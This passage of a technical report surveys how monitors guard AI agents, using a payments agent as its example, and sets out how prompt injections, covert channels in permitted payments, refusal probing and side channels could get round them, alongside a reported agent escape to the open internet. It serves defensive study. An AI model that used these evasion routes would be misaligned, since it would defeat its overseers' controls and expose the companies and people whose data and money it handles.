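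The proxy is closer to the agent than a filter on the host would be, so it needs protection from the agent. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained full control of the virtual machine, because something outside the machine's kernel enforces them. A check inside the machine probably has less protection.

Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating such a list as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function it can reach through any domain on the list. If the accounts company lets its agent contact the bank's servers, it may also let the agent add payees, set up standing orders or change the account's limits. The monitor has to list the operations it permits at the bank and the account on whose behalf the agent may request them.

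### The confused deputy

The general problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. University lecture slides with the same title explain what went wrong. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users couldn't change. A user named the billing file as the debugging output file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

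The compiler had the user's permission to write to the user's directory and the system's permission to write to the billing file. The check tested only whether the compiler had permission, not whether the person who had chosen the file had any right to it. GNU's *confused deputy* says this problem can arise when designation is separated from authorization, so that one party chooses the object and another party's permission makes the action possible.

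The changed bank details fit this description. The payment tool has the company's permission to spend money, but whoever edits the supplier database chooses where the money goes, even if they have no authority to make payments.

The usual remedy is a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler a reference to the output file. The user would have had no reference to the billing file, so the attack would have failed.

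Capabilities alone wouldn't have stopped the leak from Cowork. The attacker was allowed to store files in their own account, and the API key gave the agent the same permission. The agent then read the files with the user's permission and uploaded them with the attacker's. Anthropic's proxy works because it limits which permissions the agent may use, even if someone else supplies a valid one.

### What "provably secure" assumes

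Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, claim a proof that a monitor keeps an agent safe even if the model is a superhuman adversary that knows all the rules. Their monitor uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The agent submits each action in a fixed format, and a parser translates it into a formula *a*. The solver then checks

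*s* ∧ *a* ∧ Φ,

where *s* describes the current state and Φ contains the safety rules. If the three contradict each other, the monitor blocks the action. Otherwise it allows it.

The proof that every state satisfies Φ uses the same induction as the soundness theorem, and only the case of an allowed action is new. For that case, the proof assumes Structured Intent Fidelity, meaning that the real action does what the formula describes and has no other side effects. If the solver finds no contradiction, Wu and colleagues conclude that the new state also satisfies Φ.

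David and colleagues' theorem covers only the monitor's record. Wu and colleagues draw a conclusion about the agent's real states by assuming that the record matches them. Most of what their theorem adds comes from this assumption. It would be false in the case of supplier 17, where the formula would describe a payment to an approved supplier but the tool would pay someone else.

The proof needs the tool to carry out exactly the action that the solver checked. That action doesn't have to reflect what the model wants, and the model can lie about its reasons without breaking the rules, so calling the assumption one of "intent" makes it sound stronger than it needs to be. Wu and colleagues protect part of the link between the checked action and the real one well. Their parser ignores any proof the model supplies and takes the formula's values directly from the proposed action, so the agent can't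 describe one payment to the solver and submit another.

The proof is also weak because the solver shows only that the action, the state and the rules *can* be true together, not that the action must leave the rules satisfied. Suppose £450 has gone out today, the limit is £500 and the agent proposes another £100. A correct translation includes the equation "new total = £450 + £100", so the solver finds that £550 exceeds the limit and the monitor blocks the payment. If the translation omits the equation, the solver can set the new total to zero and find no contradiction, so the monitor allows the payment.

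A safer test allows an action only if it could not lead to any state that breaks the rules. With the equation missing, the solver would find a possible total above £500 and the monitor would refuse the action. The two tests give the same result whenever the translation determines the next state exactly, as Wu and colleagues' formula for transfers does. The safer test protects against an incomplete translation but not against a wrong one.

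Their experiments provide little evidence about the assumption, because none of the reported attacks relied on a tool that did something different from its description. In a simulated transfer task with a limit of 500, models tried to split a large transfer into small ones or to raise the limit without enough privilege. The monitor was 100% accurate with all five models that produced valid runs, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A checker that considered each action separately scored 50% with four of the models, mainly because it kept no running total. In a second test, a model spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data to the public internet and failed, because reading the data barred its session from the outside network.

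Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reliable translation remains unsolved for open-ended tasks, and that using another neural model for it would bring back the uncertainty they want to remove. They also say the monitor proves only that actions obey the listed rules, so an agent can exploit gaps in those rules. Their best support for the assumption is that the set of actions is small enough for people to check every translation by hand. That is realistic for a payment tool with three arguments, but much less so for a shell.

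### Remedies

Four kinds of remedy make the record more likely to match the action. Each one prevents a different error.

| Remedy | Accounts-agent example | Error it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tool interface | The payment tool accepts only an account number and an amount in pence | The monitor misreads a free-text request | The tool does something that its declaration leaves out |
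| Credential tied to one operation | The bank accepts a token once, for £100 to one account | The tool uses an approval for a different payment | Somebody issues the token for the wrong account |
| Check at the receiving service | The bank compares the account holder's name with the supplier's | The stored account belongs to someone else | The bank doesn't know what led the agent to make the request |
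| Value the agent can name but not alter | The agent passes a reference, and trusted code supplies the account number | The agent substitutes another account | The stored number was already wrong |

Credentials in use today are often broader than the one in the table. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. This limits how long and how widely a stolen token is useful, but the token still covers many operations. The permit in *Agenra* is narrower. It covers one exact call, and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs. If the agent edits a message after a person has approved it, the old permit no longer works. The permit also fails if the agent generates the same text again, because it applies to one stored value, not to any value with the same content. Unlike the bank's token, this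 permit exists only inside the monitor, so it doesn't stop a faulty tool from doing something else with an approved call.

A receiving service can check facts the monitor doesn't have, such as who holds an account, but it may also lack facts the monitor has. For example, Anthropic's servers couldn't tell Cowork's requests from anyone else's. For a large payment, it makes sense for both the monitor and the service to run checks.

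*Agenra* relies most on values that the agent can name but not alter. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. Each tool result goes into storage, and the agent receives a *handle*, a name for the stored value. When the agent proposes a message, trusted code retrieves the values that its handles name and the monitor checks those values, so the agent can't claim to be sending the public summary while it sends the private report.

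The policy also contains an empty slot for Alice's address, which only one designated directory lookup can fill. Text on a web page can't fill it by claiming to be a directory entry. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor invalidates the slot for the rest of the task. For the accounts agent, this would catch bank details that changed between two lookups in the same task. It wouldn't catch details that a fraudster had changed the day before, because *Agenra* assumes the directory is correct.

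Rules about where a value came from can also be too weak. The first version of the report policy required only that the message be public, so the agent could send Alice unrelated public text. The developers then added a rule that the redaction tool must have produced the message. The agent could still run that tool on an attacker's text and send Alice the result, which also used up the only redaction the policy allowed. Requiring the tool's input to come from the private report blocked this and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the steps. The handles are secure only against an agent limited to making tool calls, because *Agenra* protects them with Python's object identities, which don't isolate them from other code in the same process.

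## Limiting what permitted actions can leak or be steered to do

Suppose the accounts agent can read the encryption key for the company's backups. An outside bookkeeper can see every payment in the ledger but has no right to the key. The bookkeeper plants an instruction in an invoice, and the agent starts choosing payments that together encode the key. The monitor allows them all because every payment goes to a listed supplier and stays within the limits.

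In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*. He wanted to run a program on private data without letting it pass any of the data to outsiders, and he noticed that the program could leak data even through the bill for its service. Limits on scope and budgets don't solve this problem. According to David and colleagues, limiting the information carried by the size, order or timing of permitted effects would require extra rules about statistics or time. They also class control of disclosure as only "limited" when the attacker sees everything the agent sends, because the interaction itself then discloses information.

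### Why one trace can't reveal a leak

As with the rule "reveal nothing", whether these payments leak the key depends on what the agent would have paid had the key been different. Goguen and Meseguer gave noninterference, the requirement that rules out such leaks, a precise form in 1982. Take any two runs, τ₁ and τ₂, whose inputs differ only in the secrets. Noninterference requires

Obs(τ₁) = Obs(τ₂),

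where Obs(τ) is everything the observer sees of run τ. If this holds for every such pair, the bookkeeper sees the same ledger whatever the key is, and so learns nothing about the key.

A language model chooses tokens at random, so two runs can differ even when the secret is the same. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore requires that the probability of each observation not depend on the secret. Like most guarantees of this kind, this one does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes.

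Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the general term *hyperproperty* for a condition, such as noninterference, on the whole set of traces a system can produce. Developers can test for a leak by running the agent many times with each of two keys and comparing the payments. A systematic difference between the keys shows that the agent leaks, but developers who find none have learned little about whether injected instructions missing from the test would cause a leak.

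### What the accounts agent's payments can carry

A monitor can't detect this kind of leak, but the policy limits its size. If an observer can distinguish N outcomes, seeing one reveals at most log₂ N bits. This limit, the channel's *capacity*, holds for any model, however it encodes the secret.

Suppose each payment is at most £1,000, so that ten payments can never exceed the daily total of £10,000. The agent then has 40 suppliers and 100,000 amounts in pence to choose from for each payment, or 4 million combinations:

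log₂(40 × 100,000) ≈ 21.9 bits.

Six payments can carry up to 131 bits, enough for a 128-bit key, and the policy allows ten a day. A supplier who sees only the payments it receives learns up to 16.6 bits from each, so it would need eight payments to get the key. Lowering the spending limit helps little. If payments couldn't exceed £10, each would still carry 15.3 bits, and the agent could send the key in nine payments, costing the company at most £90.

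The company can lower the capacity by giving the agent fewer choices:

| What the agent may choose | Capacity | Least needed for a 128-bit key | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any supplier and any amount up to £1,000 | 21.9 bits per payment | 6 payments | None |
| Any supplier, in whole pounds up to £1,000 | 15.3 bits per payment | 9 payments | It can't pay most invoices exactly |
| Any supplier and one of ten fixed amounts | 8.6 bits per payment | 15 payments | It can pay only standard charges |
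| Any supplier, with one fixed amount for each | 5.3 bits per payment | 25 payments | It can pay only subscriptions |
| The order of ten payments that trusted code has matched to invoices | 21.8 bits per day | 6 days | Somebody must keep a trusted list of invoices |
| Which of those ten to leave for a person, in a fixed order | 10 bits per day | 13 days | Urgent invoices can't go first |
| Nothing | 0 | The key can't leak this way | The agent no longer makes any decisions about payments |

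These figures apply if the ledger shows the supplier, amount and order of payments but not the time. If it also shows the time, and the agent can choose among 16 moments for each payment, each payment carries another four bits.

Even a low-capacity channel may leak too much. At 10 bits a day, the bookkeeper would learn 70 bits of the 128-bit key in a week and could probably find the other 58 by trying every combination on enough hardware. Some secrets, such as whether the company is about to be sold, are only one bit long. It is usually easier to keep the key where the agent can't read it.

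### Labels that follow the data

If the agent does need private data, the company can try to control where the data go. *Information-flow control* does this by attaching a label to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that works in four steps:

1. Each piece of data gets a label that says who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source.
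2. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either file is.
3. Whatever the model writes takes the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which part influenced it.
4. Before a consequential tool call runs, a fixed program checks the labels against the policy. It might refuse to send an email to an outsider if the context contains anything untrusted.

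Applied this simply, the method would stop the accounts agent from paying anyone once it had read a single invoice, because its whole context would then be untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the model needs information from the contents, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

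A policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because one answer can carry only one bit, but 128 such answers can carry an entire 128-bit key. Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets a value through for this reason, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether it was a harmless exception or a leak. They add that this option was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation.

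Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It covers secret data that the agent copies or transforms into something an outsider can see, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of action, such as which of two suppliers it pays first.

The FIDES guarantee also requires correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. They also assume that attackers can't see what passes between the agent and the model, but can alter data from untrusted sources and watch the effects of some tool calls.

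On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, FIDES stopped every attack when it had appropriate policies. Without policy checks, every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding data in variables wasn't enough to stop them all. With policy checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Its extra mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% when the checks were off.

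### A plan written before the data arrive

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further and keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the payee and the amount, and makes the payment.
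2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from the email, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the value. It can't call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse the call.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a second payment to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong payee, so CaMeL needs the fourth step. For the accounts agent, the policy might require the account number to come from the company's supplier list.

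Untrusted data can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the program pays urgent invoices today and the rest on Friday, whoever writes the invoice can choose the day. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this *branch steering*. The paper's security claim allows this because both branches were already in the trusted plan. So someone has to check that every branch is acceptable even if an attacker picks it.

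CaMeL had no proof comparable to the one for FIDES, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for information to escape its tracking. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips that branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch was skipped. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

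The second leak is outside the tracked program. When CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt, ordinary Python code around the interpreter starts another. Whether an attempt is blocked can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow guarantees allow one bit to leak per run, but a loop that keeps starting new runs can leak the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every step carries labels forward. They proved in Lean that its programs satisfy their probabilistic form of noninterference, including programs that ask a model for code and then run it. A program can also *endorse* untrusted data, that is, treat it as trusted. The endorsement appears in the code, where a reviewer can find it. They also proved that endorsing data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

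They then tested an agent written in this language, Randori, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. These successes need not contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover whether an endorsement was wise. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The FIDES figures are averages over the whole benchmark, not just the banking tasks, so comparing them with these results doesn't show which system is best.

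### What a refusal reveals

A monitor's answers canَ carry information, and CaMeL's retry loop is one example of this problem. Suppose a competitor wants to know whether the company buys from a certain firm. An injected instruction makes the accounts agent propose a one-penny payment to that firm. If the monitor replies that the account isn't on the list, this reveals that the company doesn't buy from the firm, and the agent can pass that on through its choice of the next permitted payment.

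*Causality Laundering* takes its title from this pattern. In the paper's main example, an agent tries to read a protected file and the monitor refuses. The wording of the refusal shows that the file exists, and the agent then emails that fact to an outsider. A system that labels only the results of successful calls misses the leak, because the refused call returned no data to label. An attacker can also combine the results of many probes to map what the company protects, or disguise the information with a harmless calculation before sending it.

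ARM, the monitor in that paper, records each refusal and links it to the agent's next tool call. It then refuses any call that traces back to such a link. In a hand-built test, ARM blocked the email about the protected file, while a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session let it through. ARM also did better in two other hand-built scenarios, in which untrusted data reached an outgoing message through an intermediate tool or through one field of a contact record. The tests didn't use a language model, and they don't show how often ARM blocks harmless work.

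ARM probably blocks unrelated actions often, because it can't detect whether a refusal influenced the model and so treats the next action as suspect. If an agent is refused because it mistyped a file name, ARM also refuses its next action, even an unrelated one. Read literally, the published algorithm records this as a new refusal and blocks the following action too, and so on for the rest of the session. The paper acknowledges that an agent can escape the check by making an intermediate call before using what it learned from the refusal.

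For the accounts agent, it may be simpler to limit the information in refusals. The monitor in the accounts policy can refuse a payment because of the account, the amount, the daily total or the number of payments. If it gives the reason, each reply has five possible values (counting "allowed") and carries up to 2.3 bits. Replying only "allowed" or "refused" cuts this to at most one bit. If the monitor also ends the session after three refusals, an attacker can't keep asking. But an honest agent whose payment is £50 over the limit won't know what to correct.

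### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Noninterference would forbid much of what agents are meant to do. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, and the accounts agent has to let invoices influence its payments. An operator could list every exception, but would need a new list for each task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model reads untrusted text as data and never obeys it. An agent has *relative security* if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two secrets, some input would also distinguish them through the reference agent.

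The calendar assistant passes this test when an injection tells it to send the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have received the same reply. It fails if an injection makes it send a password reset code, which the reference agent never sends. The bookkeeper also fails the test when attacked, because its payments then depend on the key, whereas a reference agent that pays invoices as written makes the same payments whatever the key is.

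Relative security limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly. Suppose the reference agent lets people guess a 128-bit key and tells them whether they were right. An attacker can tell any two keys apart by guessing one of them. An attacked agent that sends out the whole key in one message is therefore relatively secure, even though finding the key by guessing through the reference agent would take infeasibly long.

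A second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same comparison to what an attacker can make the agent do. Let T(τ) be the sequence of trusted inputs in run τ, such as the user's request, and TE(τ) the sequence of trusted inputs and effects in the order they happened. If two runs have the same T but different TE, something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker's text, changed what the agent did. An agent has *relative integrity* if, for each run in such a pair, the reference agent has a run with the same TE that starts from the same memory and trusted inputs. The reference agent may read different untrusted text in that run.

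Dongol's example is an agent that a user has asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The plan contains one payment, to the payee and for the amount that the invoice states:

| What the invoice contains | What the agent does if it obeys | Could the reference agent do the same? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Makes the stated payment | Yes, from the same invoice | Accepted |
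| An instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory instead | Yes, from an invoice that names Mallory as payee | Accepted |
| An instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, because no invoice leads to a second payment | Rejected |
| An instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays, then deletes the email | No, because the plan never deletes anything | Rejected |

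Accepting the changed payee is reasonable even though Mallory gets the money, because the injection gives the attacker no new power. Anyone who can write the instruction into the invoice can also write "Mallory" in the payee field, and then even an agent that ignores every injection will pay Mallory. To prevent this, the company has to fix the plan, which pays whomever the invoice names.

If the plan checks each payee against the supplier list, the company can prove, without considering injections, that the reference agent pays only listed accounts. If the real agent has relative integrity, it also pays only listed accounts in every run whose effects an attacker can change.

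Since TE records order, relative integrity also catches an attack that delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it. It doesn't catch ordinary bugs. For example, an agent that pays Mallory regardless of what the invoice says satisfies Dongol's definition, because its effects don't depend on the attacker. The definition also rejects an agent that sometimes deletes an email by chance, because its effects vary even without an attack. He describes a variant that holds the model's random choices fixed, so that only changes caused by the attacker count as violations.

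### When a leak and an action combine

An agent can have relative security and relative integrity and still be unsafe. For example, a support desk might release a customer's order details to anyone whose email contains the right credential, such as a name and postcode. The agent's plan passes the email and the correct credential to a quarantined model to check whether they match. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can then get the details by writing an email that causes the model to report a match.

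Relative security holds because the reference agent already lets people test guesses, giving the details for a right guess and refusing a wrong one. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer would have received the same reply. But each argument relies on a different run of the reference agent. An attacker using the reference agent must know or guess each customer's credential, while the persuasive email works for every customer.

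Dongol therefore defines *relative robustness*, which adds a condition to relative integrity. Whenever two attacked runs leak something, two runs of the reference agent with the same attacker input must reproduce both the leak and the effects. The support desk fails this condition because no single email can get the reference agent to reveal the details of customers with two different credentials.

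To see whether real models make this mistake, Dongol replayed records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts meant to admit only people who know an access code. He looked at 77 prompts that accepted their own code and refused a wrong guess. The same input, which contained none of the codes, had got past 43 of them. Players in the game guard pretend money, so Dongol imagined that each prompt protected a private record instead. The remedy is to have ordinary code check the credential and use the model only to find it in the email. The agent then has relative robustness whatever the model does.

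Dongol also judged common defences, using a small model agent for each:

| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No | No |
| Withdraw risky tools when the agent first reads untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw them only after it has also read a secret | No | No | No |
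| Allow web requests to one fixed address only | Yes | No | No |
| Quarantined model without labels | No | Yes | No |
| Quarantined model with labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person approves the use of a tool | No | No | No |
| A person approves the exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Dongol's worst-case assumption, marking untrusted text fails because the model follows injected instructions anyway. Fixing the web address stops data from leaving in the request, but an injection can still trigger a request that isn't in the plan. Approving a tool fails because an injected call can use the approval before the planned call does.

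For the third row, Dongol proves that all three guarantees hold for every plan if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read, and doesn't restore them during that session. But an agent that pays bills has to read the bill first, so it loses the payment tool before it can pay. In a model of one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, this defence stopped both the injected payment and the genuine one. A list of permitted payees let the genuine payment through and stopped payments to strangers, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

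### What the proofs assume and leave out

Dongol checked both sets of theorems with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean. The theorems apply only if trusted code runs a plan that was complete before the agent read any untrusted text. The accounts agent as first described doesn't work this way, because its model reads an invoice and then chooses the next action. It has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow, so these definitions don't apply to it until the company redesigns it.

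The proofs also cover only some of the ways a model could behave under attack. In the main theorems, the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and fixes in advance when it obeys them. The arguments of an injected call may depend on secrets, but whether the call is made may not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. The theorems therefore don't cover an agent that probes the monitor and changes course after a refusal.

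The installation must meet several conditions. The monitor must decide on every tool call and every untrusted read, and attackers must not see its refusals. A new session must erase everything the model retains from untrusted text. Attackers must be unable to write to any source the plan trusts, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. Tools whose replies depend on the request are also excluded. For example, if an attacker runs the agent's search engine, the query may contain private data, and the attacker can read it before choosing the reply.

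The guarantees in the table ignore timing and other side channels. For example, suppose that under approval of the exact call, a user approves one reply, and an injection makes the agent try to send a secret first. The monitor blocks the secret unless it is identical to the approved reply. If they match, the monitor allows the injected call and refuses the planned one, so the recipient gets the same single message, but one step earlier. An attacker who can measure the delay learns whether the secret equals the reply, and Dongol proves that the agent is no longer relatively secure against that attacker.

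## Verifying and testing the monitor and what it runs on

The theorems so far are about mathematical models of monitors, but the accounts company has to run a program, on an operating system and a processor that may have faults of their own. A proof can cover every input, but only for the parts that somebody has described in logic, while testing shows how the real system behaves on just the inputs that were tried.

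### What a machine-checked proof covers

Even the accounts monitor is too large to test completely. With 40 suppliers and 200,000 possible amounts in pence, 8 million different payments satisfy the supplier list and the £2,000 limit. The monitor's two totals can take about 11 million combinations of values. Testing every payment with every combination would take nearly three years at a million checks a second. A proof avoids this because it covers all amounts and totals at once.

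To prove something in Lean, a person writes definitions, a theorem about them and a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody else has to follow the argument, but somebody still has to read the definitions and the theorem. If the definition of "satisfies the policy" leaves out the daily limit, Lean can't detect the omission and would accept a correct proof of a theorem that is no use to the company.

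A proof can also contain a gap that its author meant to fill later, or depend on an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *Agenra* runs an audit that rejects both.

David and colleagues publish a table that matches each claim in their paper with a Lean theorem and lists what the theorem assumes. The table shows that Lean checked less than a quick reading of the paper might suggest. For example, Lean checked the proof that an algorithm can decide whether an event is admissible, but David and colleagues worked out the algorithm's running time by hand.

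Their Lean code also includes a small model of an installation that changes over time, as when a developer swaps one tool for another. The model represents an installation as the traces the agent might propose and a yes-or-no value that records whether mediation is on. The Lean proof shows that if mediation starts on and no change turns it off, every trace that takes place satisfies the contract. In a real installation, mediation depends instead on firewall rules, credentials and running processes, and somebody has to show that together they keep it on.

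### From the proved model to running code

David and colleagues don't supply a monitor, so a company that wants to use their theorem has to write one and show that it behaves like the model. Khan did this for SoundGate by running the model and the program on the same random operations. *Agenra* leaves less to show, because the functions that its developers proved things about are the ones that decide live calls. A call goes through these steps:

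1. The agent proposes a call that refers to stored values by their handles. Python code translates the handles and sends the call to a separate Lean process.
2. The Lean process decodes the call and checks it against the policy and the record of earlier calls. If it allows the call, it charges the permission and uses up any approval.
3. Python runs the tool.
4. Python reports the result to the Lean process, which updates its records before the agent gets a handle for the new value.

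The proofs cover the decision in step 2 and the update in step 4, but not the Python code, which could send the Lean process one amount and the payment tool another. The agent framework can also defeat the check by logging a correct refusal from the Lean process as an error and running the tool anyway.

Some parts of the Lean process are unproved too. The developers assume that the code that decodes each call and the basic tests on labels are correct. Some of their proofs cover simplified companion models instead of the live functions.

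| | David and colleagues | *Agenra* |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | Every trace that the mathematical monitor allows satisfies the contract | Selected properties of the live functions, such as charging a permission before the tool runs and using each approval once |
| Tested | Nothing on a running system | Agreement between two implementations, effects in real databases, altered policies, and live agents |
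| Assumed about the software | Somebody writes a monitor that follows the definition | The Python translation, the Lean compiler and the code that runs tools are correct |
| Assumed about the tools and data | Event extraction describes each effect and disclosure correctly | Tools do only what developers declared, and the labels on data are right |
| Assumed about the installation | Every modelled effect reaches the monitor first, and refused effects don't happen | The same, and the system handles one call at a time |

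The proved version, which runs as a Lean process, is fast enough for ordinary use. On tasks of three to five calls, the median time was 1.27–3.04 milliseconds with Lean and 0.76–1.52 milliseconds with an equivalent monitor in Python. Setting up a task took about 22 milliseconds with Lean and 0.05 milliseconds with Python.

The Python version is also useful for testing. When the developers studied the increase in Dyad's message quota, both versions agreed with separately written equations and with the effects in a database on all 4,272 replays. This agreement makes a translation error less likely, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, such as a wrong tool declaration. To test that case, the developers deliberately registered a deletion tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. This didn't contradict the theorems, which assume that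 declarations are complete.

The developers also use the live functions to search for bad runs before an agent starts. The search tries every tool with every earlier value as each argument, and every tool result on a list the developers supply, up to a chosen number of events. For the application that sends a report to Alice, a search of up to six events visited 66,575 points and took less than a second. A search of up to eight events visited 12.3 million points and took about two and a half minutes, so the method suits only short tasks.

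The search found no violation under the original policy, and it found the second send that a higher quota permits. It also checks whether any run completes the task. With a limit of four or five events, no run violated the policy, but none delivered the report either, so the absence of violations showed little.

### A kernel with a proof

*Agenra*'s Lean process needs the operating system's kernel to keep other programs out of its memory. The kernel has full control of the hardware and decides which memory and devices each program may use. A fault in the kernel could let the agent alter the monitor or bypass the monitor and contact the bank directly.

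seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that contains only what needs full control of the hardware and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. Since then, according to the seL4 Foundation, they have extended the proof to the binary, the machine code that the processor runs, and proved that the specification implies strong security properties. The correctness proof also rules out whole classes of common programming errors, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks among them.

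One of the security properties is a form of noninterference. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* reports a proof of it for the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel, rather than for a simplified model. This is about as close as anyone has come to meeting Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

The seL4 proof took a great deal of work. *seL4 and capability kernels*, an anonymous set of notes, puts it at about 400,000 lines and 21 person-years, which would be about 45 lines of proof for each line of C. These figures are rough at best. The notes also claim that nobody has proved the compiler's output correct, but the seL4 Foundation contradicts this.

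The proof has premises of its own:

- **Hardware.** The processor has to behave as the model describes. Devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, need separate attention because they could overwrite the kernel.
- **Start-up and assembly code.** The article *seL4*, which describes the original proof, assumes that the boot code and the hand-written assembly code are correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs, says that people have reviewed these parts thoroughly by hand, along with the code that manages caches.
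- **Compiler.** The original proof assumed a correct compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, but only on supported processors and with the right build settings.
- **Configuration.** Not every property holds on every platform, so the company would have to look up what the developers have proved for its own hardware.
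- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's storage. It doesn't cover what a program can learn by measuring how long things take.

The timing gap comes partly from processor hardware. When a processor switches from one program to another, traces of the first program stay in its caches and affect the speed of the second. Sison (2026) describes tests of one x86 and two Arm platforms, none of which had instructions to clear many of these traces, so some timing channels could not be closed. Sison and others are working to add protection against timing channels to the seL4 proofs.

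How much this matters depends on what the company claims. A timing channel might let the agent learn a secret that the monitor holds, so a claim that the agent can't learn the backup key is weaker. But the channel can't make the monitor allow a payment, so it doesn't affect a claim that the agent never pays more than £10,000 a day.

Suppose the company runs the agent and the monitor as separate programs on seL4 and gives only the monitor access to the network. If the premises hold and the configuration is right, the agent can't contact the bank directly or change the monitor's memory. That is strong evidence for two of Anderson's requirements, but it doesn't show that the monitor adds up payments correctly. The monitor's code needs its own proof, and so does any other program with access to the network.

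### Isolation software without a proof

Most agents run on systems other than seL4. A container is a group of programs that the host's kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine. An agent in a container therefore shares the host's kernel, usually Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates the agent from the host. These systems have no proof comparable to seL4's. The seL4 Foundation says the proof makes its kernel unique.

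People trust ordinary isolation software because attackers have worked on it for years and developers have fixed the flaws they found. Anthropic, for example, runs code for its chat product in gVisor, which handles a program's system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. It also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. Anthropic reports that these and its hypervisors have been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed and let files leave through an approved domain. It advises being wary of custom components.

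The monitor will usually be the newest and least tested part of the enforcement path, because it is specific to the company while the isolation software is general. It is also the easiest part to cover with a proof, because it is small. The company can focus its proof effort on the monitor and use established software for everything below it.

A component should be judged by whether people have attacked it in the role it now has, since long use elsewhere doesn't guarantee that it will hold as a barrier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that isolated test agents had only one permitted way to get software from outside, an internal service, which failed as a barrier, and agents reached the open internet. The service was another company's package manager, so avoiding custom code would not have prevented this.

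### Testing the premises

Nobody can prove all the premises, so the company has to test the ones it can't prove by attempting actions that must fail. The tests should use a practice account at the bank and check the bank's records, because a payment that bypasses the monitor won't appear in the monitor's own log.

| Attempt | Required result | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the bank from inside the agent's environment | No connection | Nothing goes round the monitor |
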